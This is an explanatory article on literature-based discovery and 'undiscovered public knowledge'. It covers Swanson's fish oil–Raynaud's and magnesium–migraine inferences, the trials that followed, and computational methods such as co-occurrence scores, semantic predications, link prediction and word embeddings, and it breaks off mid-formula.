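# Undiscovered knowledge in existing literature and data

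## What does it mean for knowledge to be recorded but undiscovered?

By 1990 physiologists had shown that an infusion of arginine, an amino acid common in food, makes the body release growth hormone. A separate group of papers had shown that growth hormone raises the blood level of somatomedin C, a hormone with several beneficial effects. Nobody had connected the two findings in print and asked whether arginine taken by mouth would raise somatomedin C. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, did so that year using only published papers, and his inference led medical researchers to propose a clinical trial. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a 1996 paper by Swanson and Neil Smalheiser, reviews seven such cases, including this one.

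In 1986 Swanson introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge that published work implies but that nobody has yet drawn from it. Literature-based discovery is the search for new hypotheses by connecting published findings that nobody has connected before. The record is everything that people have published or stored in a form that others can consult, including papers, books, patents, data sets and archives. Latent knowledge is a broader term for true claims that the record supports but that nobody has stated or noticed. Some of these claims follow from combining papers, but they can also be patterns in stored measurements or theorems that follow from axioms mathematicians already accept. How much latent knowledge the record holds, and how much of it anyone could extract without a new observation, are open questions.

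### Public and private knowledge

Swanson used "public knowledge" to mean what the record contains, whether or not anyone knows it. He set aside private knowledge, which is what somebody knows and is the usual sense of "knowledge". This distinction is useful in practice because an investigator can search print for an earlier mention of arginine and somatomedin C together but cannot search the minds of every physiologist.

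Wilson (1977), a librarian, had made a similar distinction a decade before in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, which described the public stock of knowledge as "at once more and less" than the sum of what individuals know. It is less because people never publish much of what they know, and more because a discovery made a century ago can remain part of it in the archives when no living person has looked at it. Wilson's public stock is wider than Swanson's, though, because it includes the experience that a doctor or lawyer builds up over a career and offers for a fee, which is not part of the record until someone writes it down.

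Swanson took the philosophical basis for his version from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) divided the universe into three interacting parts. World 1 contains physical things. World 2 contains mental states such as pains, thoughts and decisions. World 3 contains the products of the human mind, such as languages, stories, theories, symphonies and aeroplanes. A copy of *Hamlet* is a world 1 object, while the play itself, the same in every edition, belongs to world 3. Popper counted theories as real because people use them to change the physical world, with far greater effect than a tool like a screwdriver has.

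Ten years earlier, Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, had argued that scientific knowledge is "knowledge without a knower". He imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places. Libraries take the volumes, but they are too cumbersome to use, and many of the figures are never read. He held that each figure is still objective knowledge, because it is enough that somebody could read and understand it. He also imagined a catastrophe that destroys all machines and everyone's memory of how to use them. Civilisation recovers after much suffering if the libraries and the ability to learn from them survive, but it does not return for many millennia if the libraries are destroyed too.

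For Swanson, the most important part of Popper's argument concerns unintended consequences. In Popper's view, people invented the counting numbers but did not choose which would be prime, and facts about the primes are hard to discover. Similarly, when one medical team publishes on arginine and another on somatomedin C, together they create a logical link that neither planned. Doroudi (2023), in *What is a related work?*, notes that Swanson's original 1986 essay placed literature-based discovery in world 3 for this reason, and compared the functions people use to search the literature with scientific theories.

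Many philosophers reject world 3. In Popper's account of the objection, a physicalist will insist that only the printed copies, the recordings and the traces in people's brains exist, and that an abstract symphony or theory beyond them is a fiction. Swanson's programme is compatible with physicalism. It requires only that somebody who read both sets of papers could infer something that no reader has yet inferred, and a physicalist can agree to that. Popper's inclusion of false theories in world 3 causes more trouble in practice. The record also contains errors, and a false finding joined to a true one can imply something false, so only the true unnoticed implications of the record are latent knowledge.

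### Four ways for a finding to be latent

1. Someone stated the finding, and later readers forgot or overlooked it. Gregor Mendel published the experiments on peas that founded genetics in 1866, and biologists, as Bawden (2004), in *Forgotten and undiscovered knowledge*, recounts, largely ignored them until the turn of the century.
2. Separate statements imply the finding, and nobody has combined them. Swanson's best-known case joined reports that fish oil makes blood less viscous to reports that people with Raynaud's disease, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers and toes, can have unusually viscous blood.
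3. The finding is a pattern in data, and nobody has examined the data for it. In 2007 astronomers reported the first known fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves a few thousandths of a second long, from recordings that a telescope in Australia had made in 2001.
4. The finding follows from premises that people already accept, and nobody has proved it. Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, waited more than 350 years until Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

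Mendel's case doesn't quite fit the definition of latent knowledge, because he stated his results. According to one explanation that Bawden reports, his contemporaries missed the relevance of those results to the mechanism of inheritance. A forgotten paper often states a finding plainly but not its importance for some other question.

The boundaries between the four are not sharp, and others have classified undiscovered knowledge differently. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, listed undrawn conclusions and hidden correlations, but also solutions to analogous problems and published evidence that refutes or qualifies a hypothesis without anyone having noticed. Swanson and Smalheiser found something of the last kind. Clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, might protect people against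 Alzheimer's disease. When they searched for indirect links between the two, they found one suggesting that the drug might instead worsen patients' cognitive problems. Apparently nobody had reported that possibility, so they wrote to a neurology journal about it.

### The two-worlds test

Some questions cannot be answered from the existing record, however well anyone reads it. A claim is latent only if the record would differ depending on whether the claim was true. For example, the record cannot show whether rain fell on some empty patch of the Pacific on a given afternoon in 1700 if no ship was there to log it. Nor can it settle a question that Swanson and Smalheiser raised about their own cases, whether somebody had already thought of the connection and kept quiet. If a physiologist had privately guessed at the arginine link in 1980, the published papers would have been the same.

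In mathematics, the test must instead be whether the axioms settle the question, because a theorem is true in every world where its axioms hold. Some statements are undecidable, which means that a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes them. One of the sentences Popper used in 1968 to illustrate a use of the word "knowledge" was that, as far as logicians could then tell, Fermat's last theorem might be undecidable, though it turned out not to be.

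Most claims of interest fall between the extremes. A world in which the claim is true would probably have left a different record from one in which it is false, but either could have left the record that exists. For example, physiologists knew that tumour necrosis factor, bacterial endotoxin and some other substances promote sleep, and that they also stimulate phospholipases, a family of enzymes that break down fats in cell membranes. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested that the enzymes might be involved in sleep, but the substances may instead have two unrelated effects. The overlap is more likely if the enzymes are involved, so it supports the idea but cannot settle it, and Swanson and Smalheiser proposed experiments to test it.

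Probability theory makes "counts in favour" exact. Write the odds on a claim as the chance that it is true against the chance that it is false. Then

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if the claim is true) / P(record if the claim is false).

When the last fraction equals 1, the record gives no information, which is the case the two-worlds test identifies. Suppose that a claim starts with a 10 per cent chance of being true, odds of 1 to 9, and that a small study is three times as likely to give a positive result if the claim is true as if it is false. One positive study brings the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. Three independent ones multiply the starting odds by 27 and bring them to 27 to 9, or 75 per cent. Each study alone is weak evidence, and if the three appear in journals with no readers in common, readers may not notice that together they make the claim probably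 true. Davies listed the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests as one of his forms. The tests must be independent because, if all three teams made the same mistake, the second and third studies add little or nothing.

### Hypothesis and discovery

A hypothesis is a claim put forward for testing. It becomes a supported hypothesis when evidence makes it more probable. A discovery is a claim that is true, new when made, and backed by evidence good enough that competent people in the field should accept it.

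Swanson's proposal about arginine reached the middle stage. Published work supported it, but physiologists had measured the release of growth hormone after infusing arginine into the blood, while Swanson's inference was about swallowed arginine, which must first pass through the gut and the liver. Only a trial could show whether the effect also occurred when people swallowed arginine. Swanson and Smalheiser described the purpose of linking two literatures as drawing attention to an association that "may be worth investigating". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, says that Swanson's method in general still has to be followed by independent experimental tests, such as clinical trials.

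How much work it takes to turn a hypothesis into a discovery depends on how the finding was hidden. A mathematician who finds a valid proof has already made the discovery. Someone who opens a forgotten paper may find the evidence alongside the claim, as Mendel's readers did. A pattern in old data can be an accident of the sample, and usually needs checking against data that were not used to find it. An inference across two medical literatures generally needs the most further work, since each link may hold only for the patients, doses and conditions of its own studies.

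A discovery may be new only to the person who makes it, and a program that "discovers" what a specialist could have found in a textbook has made a discovery of this kind. Swanson and Smalheiser looked for knowledge that was new to the world, and they checked citations to test for this. They claimed only that nobody may have considered two literatures together if no paper in one cites a paper in the other and no third paper cites both together. They were right to be cautious, because a search that finds no earlier mention of an idea supports only a conjecture that the idea is new, and one overlooked article can refute it. Bawden recalls a comparison of sources on chemical hazards, more than twenty years before he wrote, in which one important piece of information turned up only in an outdated printed reference book that had survived largely by luck. Searches also can't find what people knew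 privately. In practice, "new to the world" means absent from as much of the record as somebody has managed to search.

### Why pairs of topics outgrow topics

MEDLINE, the main index of biomedical papers, held about 8 million records when Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in 1996. PubMed, the larger public database that now contains it, had more than 37 million in 2024 and has been growing by more than a million a year, so it probably holds about 40 million in 2026. Reading all of those papers at ten a day would take about 11,000 years.

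Scientists cope by specialising. When a specialty grows too large to follow, it tends to split, so a growing literature produces more specialties but not, in general, bigger ones. Each stays readable. The difficulty is in the connections between them. Any one of n topics can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2.

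Doubling the number of specialties roughly quadruples the number of pairs of specialties, from 499,500 pairs with 1,000 specialties to 1,999,000 with 2,000. Swanson and Smalheiser observed that a literature cannot for long grow faster than the community that writes it. But even if the number of researchers doubles along with the number of specialties, the number of pairs per researcher still roughly doubles.

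Finer divisions make the numbers much larger. The Unified Medical Language System, the US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of biomedical terms, covered more than a million concepts in March 2006, according to Bekhuis. A million concepts make about 500 billion pairs, or some 12,500 for every paper in PubMed today. Nearly all of these pairs must be worthless, since most concepts have nothing to do with each other. Economists have tried to model how many combinations are useful. The formula gives only the number of pairs someone would have to search, not the amount of undiscovered knowledge among them.

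No community of readers could go through half a trillion pairs one at a time, and Swanson and Smalheiser were already using software to narrow the search in the 1990s. Researchers can now use language models too, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. People also use them to search the literature, reason through problems and run code.

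## How did Swanson find the fish oil and magnesium links, and did they hold up?

Swanson proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, and in 1988 that a shortage of magnesium might contribute to migraine. He reached both ideas by searching indexes and reading papers, before he had any special software. A small randomised trial later supported the fish oil idea for some patients, and by 1996 more than a dozen research groups had reported evidence for the magnesium idea. Critics have disputed how new the fish oil idea was, and how much of the work was due to a repeatable method rather than to Swanson himself.

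### From Raynaud's disease to fish oil

Swanson's inferences follow what researchers call the ABC model. One set of papers connects A to B, another connects B (the linking term) to C, and nobody has connected A to C. In this case A turned out to be fish oil, and C was Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotional upset makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes spasm, cutting off blood flow.

Eugene Garfield, founder of the Institute for Scientific Information, described Swanson's search as trial and error in *Linking literatures* (1994). Swanson began with papers on Raynaud's disease and found that "blood", one of the subheadings that MEDLINE's indexers attach to papers, was important in them. He then looked for papers on anything that alters the features of the blood that are abnormal in Raynaud's patients, and fish oil stood out. Ronald Kostoff of the US Office of Naval Research and his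 co-authors reviewed two decades of such work. In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) remarked that Swanson did not seem to have a formal way of generating intermediate topics such as blood.

He ended up with three main linking terms: blood viscosity, which is the blood's resistance to flow; platelet aggregation, the clumping of the small cell fragments that start a clot; and vascular reactivity, the readiness of blood vessels to narrow or widen when stimulated. Studies of fish oil, and especially of its fatty acid eicosapentaenoic acid, reported changes in all three. Studies of Raynaud's disease suggested that the same kinds of changes would help patients. Swanson's argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about Raynaud's.

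The conclusion could be wrong even if every article is right. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter in a cold finger, or thick blood might accompany Raynaud's disease without causing the attacks. Swanson therefore claimed only that the oil might help.

### Why the missing citations mattered

Swanson also needed to know whether somebody had already made the connection. According to Garfield, he checked the Science Citation Index for citation links between the papers on fish oil and those on Raynaud's disease, and found none. Kostoff and colleagues add that the papers on the disease did not mention eicosapentaenoic acid. Swanson then studied both groups of papers to judge whether the idea made medical sense.

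In a 1987 article, Swanson reported that neither citations nor index terms had helped to reveal the connection. Small and Garfield (1989) replied in a letter to the same journal that he had used citations too narrowly. He had looked only for direct citations between the two groups of articles and for short links such as co-citation, where a third paper cites one article from each group. They thought the real path might have several steps, with a third group of papers, on blood, linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease. In their own maps of science, work on AIDS and work on a human leukaemia virus had formed separate clusters one year, joined only by a chain of co-citations. The clusters merged in a later year, after researchers discovered the causal connection between the virus and AIDS. Longer paths would produce many more candidate hypotheses, which Small and Garfield thought might be a good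 thing.

Swanson (1989), in *Response*, welcomed the idea as a way to produce guesses but used citations to check whether a hypothesis is new. Many co-citations mean that other people have already brought the two literatures together and almost certainly noticed the connection, so the hypothesis can be dropped. Few or no co-citations suggest that it is new and worth studying.

This test checks only whether a link is new. Unrelated subjects also have no citations in common, so the gap is meaningful only when the investigator already has a plausible reason to think the subjects are connected. The test also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of each literature, which was the focus of Kostoff's criticism.

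### The Albany trial

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College in New York reported preliminary results of a fish oil trial in April 1988, less than two years after Swanson's paper. They published the full trial in 1989 as *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or, as a placebo, olive oil. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking which. The daily fish oil dose contained 3.96 grams of eicosapentaenoic acid and 2.64 grams of docosahexaenoic acid, another fatty acid. From week 12 to week 17 everyone took olive oil.

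Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which occurs without any other illness, and others had secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies a disease such as scleroderma, a hardening of the skin and connective tissue. The team measured blood pressure and flow in the patients' fingers in room air and in water baths at 40, 25, 15 and 10 degrees Celsius. They timed the start of an attack with a stopwatch, counting an attack as starting when flow and pressure in the finger stopped.

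In the fish oil group, the median time before an attack rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes at six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's gained most. Of the 11 who took fish oil and had an attack in the first test, 5 could not be made to have one at the six-week or twelve-week visit, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. In the coldest bath, primary patients on fish oil also had higher finger blood pressure than those on olive oil, by a reported 32 millimetres of mercury. The team concluded that fish oil improved tolerance of cold in primary but not secondary Raynaud's.

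These are encouraging results from very few people. The rise from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes compares the fish oil group with its own starting point, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with the placebo group. The 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 does compare the groups, and the team gave it a p-value of 0.05, but the reader can check how easily chance would produce it. Suppose that fish oil did nothing, and that 6 of these 20 patients were going to stop having attacks whatever they took. The chance that at least 5 of the 6 would fall in the group of 11 is

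[C(11,5) × C(9,1) + C(11,6)] / C(20,6) = 4,620 / 38,760, or about 12 per cent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. So luck is a live explanation for that result taken alone, though the blood pressure readings point the same way. Nor does the trial show that Swanson's linking terms were the reason for the benefit, since the oil could have worked by some other route.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, presented the trial as support for his method. He relied on the Albany team's preliminary report, which referred to patients with Raynaud's in general. The full report limited the benefit to the primary form, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than Swanson's.

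He did not say that the Albany team got the idea from him. DiGiacomo and colleagues gave their own reason for expecting a benefit, which was that omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply. Physicians who followed research on fish oil could have reached the same idea without reading Swanson. If the team did, the trial still shows that his inference was good, but his paper didn't lead them to test it.

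### Magnesium and migraine

For the second case, Swanson assembled eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involves spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that moves slowly across the surface of the brain. Magnesium can inhibit these waves, which may play a part in migraine attacks. Epilepsy is another link, because researchers had used magnesium-deficient rats as a model of epilepsy, and others had found an association between epilepsy and migraine. Garfield mentions two further linking terms, the tone of blood vessels and the hurried, competitive "type A" personality.

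Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik later reported in *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery* that Swanson had analysed 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium for this work. No article contained both halves of any of the eleven arguments, and no article that supplied one half cited an article that supplied the other. But a few earlier papers had considered magnesium and migraine directly, so the idea was not entirely new.

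The eleven connections vary in strength. Spreading depression provides a possible mechanism for a lack of magnesium to trigger an attack. But the epilepsy connection relies on an animal model and an association between two human diseases, and neither is much evidence of what causes migraine. The eleven also aren't independent tests whose odds can be multiplied together, because Swanson was looking for connections and several involve overlapping facts about nerves and blood vessels.

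Magnesium drew much more follow-up research than fish oil did. In 1994 Garfield counted at least eight research groups with confirming reports, and in 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser counted more than twelve. Their count combines two kinds of finding. Some groups reported low magnesium in people with migraine, either throughout the body or in one part of it, and others reported that patients improved when they took magnesium supplements. Low magnesium could be a result of migraine, or of something that goes with it, so only the second kind of finding tests whether magnesium helps. Counting favourable reports also leaves out any trial in which magnesium failed. The count is therefore good evidence that Swanson had picked a question worth studying, but weaker evidence about how well the treatment works.

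### The other five cases

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote that medical researchers had corroborated "several" of their seven hypotheses. The results they cited were for fish oil and for magnesium in migraine. By 1996, no one had gone further than proposing a trial of arginine. Garfield explained that a trial might be worth running because patients with degenerative diseases tend to have low blood levels of somatomedin C. He suggested that arginine might therefore help elderly patients or people emaciated by AIDS.

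The fourth case, from 1994, concerned magnesium and neurological disease. Magnesium ions in the brain help to control excitotoxicity, the damage that nerve cells suffer when other cells overstimulate them, and researchers suspect that this damage contributes to several diseases. Swanson and Smalheiser suggested studying whether dietary magnesium could affect brain function or disease. The weakness in their inference is that eating more magnesium may not change the amount that reaches nerve cells. The arginine inference had a similar weakness.

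Indomethacin and oestrogen differ from the original cases because researchers had already connected each of them with Alzheimer's disease, and only the linking terms were new. For indomethacin, the new link was the possibility that the drug makes patients' thinking worse. This is compatible with the evidence that it protects people, since a drug could slow a disease over years and still impair the thinking of those who take it.

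Published studies had reported less Alzheimer's disease among women on hormone replacement, but the reason was unknown. Swanson and Smalheiser proposed several plausible explanations that nobody had investigated, in particular oestrogen's activity as an antioxidant. These explanations were useful only if the effect was real, and women who choose hormone therapy may differ from other women in ways that affect their health, a problem that also misled researchers about hormone therapy and heart disease. Later randomised evidence went against a protective effect. In the largest trial, women aged 65 and over who took oestrogen with a progestin developed dementia more often than women on placebo.

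The seventh case, on phospholipases and sleep, included a list of substances whose effects on sleep were especially likely to involve the enzymes, and proposals for some simple experiments. It had not yet been tested when Swanson and Smalheiser wrote.

The seven cases can't show how often the method succeeds, because Swanson and Smalheiser published only the guesses they thought good enough. Swanson advised making many guesses and then throwing out the wrong ones.

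### Was fish oil a discovery?

Kostoff and colleagues argued that the fish oil hypothesis was "an incremental discovery at best". They pointed out that medical journals had carried many articles on fish oil and the circulation since the late 1970s. In 1978 Dyerberg and colleagues noted that Eskimos had high levels of eicosapentaenoic acid, few heart attacks and a tendency to bleed, and suggested that the acid might protect people against blood clots. In 1984 Woodcock and colleagues reported that fish oil improved blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease, which covers disorders of the blood vessels outside the heart and brain. Most of the hospital websites that Kostoff's team examined listed Raynaud's disease under that heading. A 1998 Scottish guideline also put Raynaud's under peripheral vascular disease, dividing the drug treatments into those for Raynaud's and those for leg pain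 caused by poor circulation.

On this view, Swanson's search missed the connection because indexers had not labelled the fish oil papers with "Raynaud's disease" and he had not searched for wider terms. Kostoff's team distinguished discovery from innovation, which they defined as promoting an existing but underused connection, and they thought that fish oil might be an innovation. They also found it hard to believe that none of the many scientists who had studied fish oil and blood viscosity had thought of Raynaud's disease.

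The last point is probably right, but it concerns private knowledge, which Swanson had set aside. He claimed that the hypothesis was missing from print. The earlier papers are a more serious problem for that claim. None of those that Kostoff and colleagues quoted mentions Raynaud's disease, and a narrowed artery in the leg is not the same disorder as a spasm in the finger, so a reader still had to make a short inference. A 1985 double-blind trial of a different oil, *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*, came even closer. Patients on the oil reported less severe attacks, and blood tests showed some effect on their platelets, although measurements of blood flow did not improve. The idea of treating Raynaud's disease with an oil that acts on platelets was thus in print before Swanson's paper, though not for fish oil.

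Kostoff and colleagues were not entirely consistent either. They searched the literature of the same period and listed about 130 potential discoveries for Raynaud's disease, including fish oil. They acknowledged that whether fish oil counts as a discovery depends on how broadly one defines the literature on the disease. It may be fairest to say that Swanson was the first to argue in print for a treatment that was one short inference from what vascular specialists already knew.

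Kostoff's team thought a searcher should do more before claiming a discovery. They proposed at least four checks: search the literature on the problem for the proposed solution, look through the papers that cite the work on the solution, search patents, and ask an expert on the problem whether the idea is new. Swanson's test of missing citations covers part of the first two. In *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, Kostoff (2008) gave examples of reported discoveries that he thought researchers should have checked more thoroughly.

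### What Arrowsmith left to the expert

Swanson outlined a systematic search procedure in 1991, and he and Smalheiser turned it into a program called Arrowsmith, which had two functions. The first, which later researchers called open discovery, started from the literature on a problem, such as a disease, and listed candidates for a second literature that might bear on it. The second, closed discovery, started from two literatures that the user had already chosen. The user searched MEDLINE for titles on each, and the program listed the words that appeared in both sets of titles, leaving out about 5,000 words that were unlikely to be informative. It then displayed the matching titles together so that the user could look for an argument connecting them.

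The user still had to do most of the thinking. When Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik ran the magnesium and migraine case through the program again, using only records from before 1988, it found 1,410 shared words and phrases. Of these, 43, or about 3 per cent, corresponded to the connections Swanson had identified, and the team could pick them out because they already knew the answer. Someone studying a new pair of subjects would have to judge the whole list. A shared word can also mislead because it may refer to different things. If a magnesium paper and a migraine paper both mention ischaemia, the first may be about the heart and the second about the brain.

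A long list of shared words isn't evidence of a connection either. When the team compared sets of papers on no particular subject, the lists were about three times as long as the one for magnesium and migraine, because such papers use a wider vocabulary. Swanson and Smalheiser said that recognising a meaningful link took a lot of expertise in the subject, and they designed the program to help people see connections, not to replace them.

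This makes it hard to say how much the method contributed. A knowledgeable reader may find links that nobody else would, but may also construct a plausible link between almost any two subjects. In *Toward Discovery Support Systems*, Gordon and Lindsay (1996) reported that they had reproduced the fish oil discovery with computer-based searches, though Kostoff's team objected that knowing the answer had guided Gordon and Lindsay's choices.

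The Scientist reported in *Program uncovers hidden connections in the literature* that information scientists had praised Swanson's work but biomedical researchers had been slow to take it up. About two decades after he and Swanson described the program, Smalheiser wrote in *Rediscovering Don Swanson* (2017) that laboratory scientists had successfully used the ABC model to analyse their findings and hypotheses, but that most scientists still did not know that free tools existed.

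## How does a program search the literature for missing links?

A program that searches for missing links must work out which concepts the literature already connects, then rank the unconnected pairs so that a person can check the best ones first. Arrowsmith looked for connections by listing the title words that two literatures shared, and left most of the ranking to the user. Later programs do more of the ranking and differ mainly in how they represent a paper's contents.

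### Counting words that occur together

The simplest sign that two concepts are connected is that authors mention them together. To reproduce the fish oil case by computer, Swanson and Smalheiser collected articles with "fish oil" in the title and looked for other terms that appeared often, such as "blood viscosity". According to *Emerging approaches in literature-based discovery* (Sebastian, Siew and Orimaye, 2017), they kept the terms that passed a threshold and repeated the search from each one. This gave them a list of possible targets, such as Raynaud's disease.

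Raw counts favour common words. "Patient" appears alongside almost every disease, and this is no evidence of a special connection. A better measure compares the count with what chance would produce. Suppose that in 1,000,000 abstracts, A occurs in 1,000 and B in 2,000. B then occurs in 0.2 per cent of all abstracts, so if the terms had nothing to do with each other, it should also occur in about 0.2 per cent of the abstracts that mention A, or 2 abstracts. If 30 abstracts mention both, the terms occur together 15 times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two terms:

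PMI(A, B) = log₂(observed joint occurrences / expected joint occurrences) = log₂(30 / 2) ≈ 3.9.

A score of 0 means that the terms occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each extra point doubles the ratio.

PMI can be badly misleading for rare terms. If A and B each occur in only one abstract, and it is the same one, the expected count is one in a million and the score is almost 20. Programs therefore usually require a minimum number of joint occurrences, but this rule can discard good evidence. Cohen, Whitfield and colleagues (2010) point out in *EpiphaNet* that Swanson's search on Raynaud's disease turned up only a few reports of raised blood viscosity.

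Kostoff's team objected that knowing the answer had guided the fish oil replication. The same objection applies to Lindsay and Gordon's 1999 replication of the magnesium and migraine case. They removed several highly ranked linking terms because they knew those terms would not lead to magnesium.

### Why open discovery explodes

Open discovery is harder than closed discovery because the program has to find the target as well as the linking terms. *Hypotheses generation as supervised link discovery with automated class labeling* (Katukuri, Xie and colleagues, 2012) summarises a procedure designed by Srinivasan. The program takes the most prominent terms in papers on A, searches for papers on each of those terms, and takes the most prominent terms in the new papers as candidates for C. It reports a candidate only if no paper deals with both A and C.

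If A has 100 linking terms and each has 100 partners, the program has 100 × 100 = 10,000 paths to consider. One more step would make a million. Some paths end at the same C, so there are fewer candidates than paths, but still far too many for anyone to check.

One remedy is a stoplist, a list of uninformative words for the program to ignore. Arrowsmith's grew to nearly 9,500 terms by 2006, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019). Such lists have to include words like "drug" and "treatment", which carry information in ordinary English but very little in a medical database. Compiling a list by hand is slow, and a medical list is of little use in another field, so some researchers generate theirs automatically from terms that occur too often.

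Another way to reduce the number of paths is to restrict the kinds of concept that can fill each position. The Unified Medical Language System assigns every concept one or more semantic types, such as "vitamin", "cell function" or "disease or syndrome". A user looking for a dietary treatment might accept only physiological functions as linking terms and only vitamins, fats and minerals as targets. If 30 of the 100 linking terms pass the filter, and 20 partners of each also pass, 600 paths remain. But the user has to guess in advance what sort of link to expect. One of Swanson's links between magnesium and migraine was the "type A" personality, and a filter for physiological functions would probably have removed it.

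The program can then rank the remaining candidates by how many linking terms lead to them. Fish oil would rank high because three linking terms connect it to Raynaud's disease. Overlapping terms can inflate the count, though, since "platelet aggregation" and "platelet function" may come from the same few papers. Thilakaratne and colleagues also think that ranking candidates by similarity, as most programs do, tends to produce only incremental discoveries.

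### Extracting statements instead of words

A high PMI between fish oil and blood viscosity doesn't show whether the oil raises or lowers viscosity, and Swanson's inference depends on the direction. Even specialists can get the direction wrong. Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač (2025), in *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery*, associate Raynaud's disease with reduced viscosity and fish oil with high viscosity, the reverse of what Swanson found. Because both associations are reversed, they still conclude that the oil might help. If only one had been reversed, the conclusion would have been that fish oil makes the disease worse.

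Semantic predications keep this information by recording a statement as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "fish oil – REDUCES – blood viscosity". SemRep, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, extracts them from titles and abstracts using grammar and a medical vocabulary. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* gives the example of "the anticonvulsant gabapentin", a phrase from which the program can extract the statement that gabapentin is an anticonvulsant. Sang, Yang and colleagues (2015) report in *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* that by April 2014 the library's database held about 70 million predications from more than 23.5 million PubMed records.

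Sang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 73 per cent of the statements SemRep extracted were correct, and it found 55 per cent of the statements it should have found. These errors compound because an ABC inference needs two statements. If the errors are independent, SemRep will find both halves of an argument about 30 per cent of the time (0.55²), and both halves of an argument it assembles will be correct about 53 per cent of the time (0.73²). SemRep is more likely to miss a claim that only one or two papers make, because it has fewer chances to extract it, and people have often missed these claims too.

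Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A Graph-Based Recovery and Decomposition of Swanson’s Hypothesis using Semantic Predications*, used predications to break down Swanson's fish oil argument. They joined the predications into a network and looked for chains linking fish oil to Raynaud's disease. They counted 19 associations in the argument, the three that people usually quote and 16 more detailed ones, and recovered 14 of them.

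This reconstruction was much more thorough than a list of shared words, but the test was easier than Swanson's original task. Cameron and colleagues describe the method as semi-automatic, and they had to add structured background knowledge to fill gaps in the papers. Thilakaratne and colleagues note that the input was only the 65 articles that Swanson's paper cited. Swanson had already picked those articles out of all of MEDLINE, which was a large part of the work. The result shows that a program can reassemble the argument once somebody has found the right papers, which is closer to closed discovery than to open discovery.

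### Scoring the gaps in a network

A program can combine all the statements in a literature into a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are the relations between them. An undiscovered connection is a missing link in this graph, and link prediction estimates which missing links should exist. Earlier programs searched outward from one or two topics the user entered, but link prediction can in principle score every unlinked pair of concepts in the graph.

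The simplest score for a pair is the number of neighbours they share, which is just the number of linking terms. The Adamic/Adar score, one of several that Katukuri and colleagues used, gives less credit for neighbours that are linked to everything:

score(A, C) = Σ 1 / log k(z),

where the sum runs over every concept z that has a link to both A and C, and k(z) is the number of concepts to which z has a link. Using logarithms to base 10, a shared neighbour with 100 links adds 1/2 to the score, and one with 10,000 links adds 1/4. Two specific linking terms therefore score 1, and beat three very general ones, which score 0.75. The base doesn't matter, since changing it multiplies every score by the same number.

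Katukuri and colleagues built their network from the abstracts of MEDLINE papers published between 1990 and 2010, linking two concepts if they occurred in the same document. They divided the papers into an earlier and a later period and collected pairs that had no link in the earlier one. A pair counted as a positive example if it gained a link in the later period and as a negative example if it did not, so nobody had to label examples by hand. They then trained a program to tell the two groups apart using scores such as Adamic/Adar and the overlap between the authors who had written about each concept.

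Automatic labelling is convenient, but it trains the program to predict which concepts researchers will write about together next. A paper reporting that a drug failed to help creates the same link as one reporting that it worked. More seriously, a true connection that nobody investigated in the later period counts as a negative example, even though it is what a search for latent knowledge should find.

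### Word embeddings and thermoelectric materials

Word embeddings need only the text, whereas predications and knowledge graphs rely on a catalogue of concepts and a program that can recognise them in text. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and training adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Two words can therefore have similar embeddings even if no document contains both. Gordon and Dumais applied an early method of this kind to the fish oil case in 1998. It did not need to generate linking terms, but it had difficulty identifying the right target.

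Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, had much better results with materials. They collected about 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. They trained Word2vec on these abstracts, a small neural network that learns to predict the words near a given word, here within eight places. The 200 numbers it learns for each word are that word's embedding. Although the researchers supplied no chemical rules, the five materials with embeddings closest to that of lithium cobalt oxide, a common battery cathode material, were all lithium-ion cathode materials.

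They then looked for new thermoelectric materials, which generate electricity from a difference in temperature. They found 7,663 compounds that had never appeared in an abstract with a word such as "thermoelectric", and ranked them by cosine similarity to that word:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

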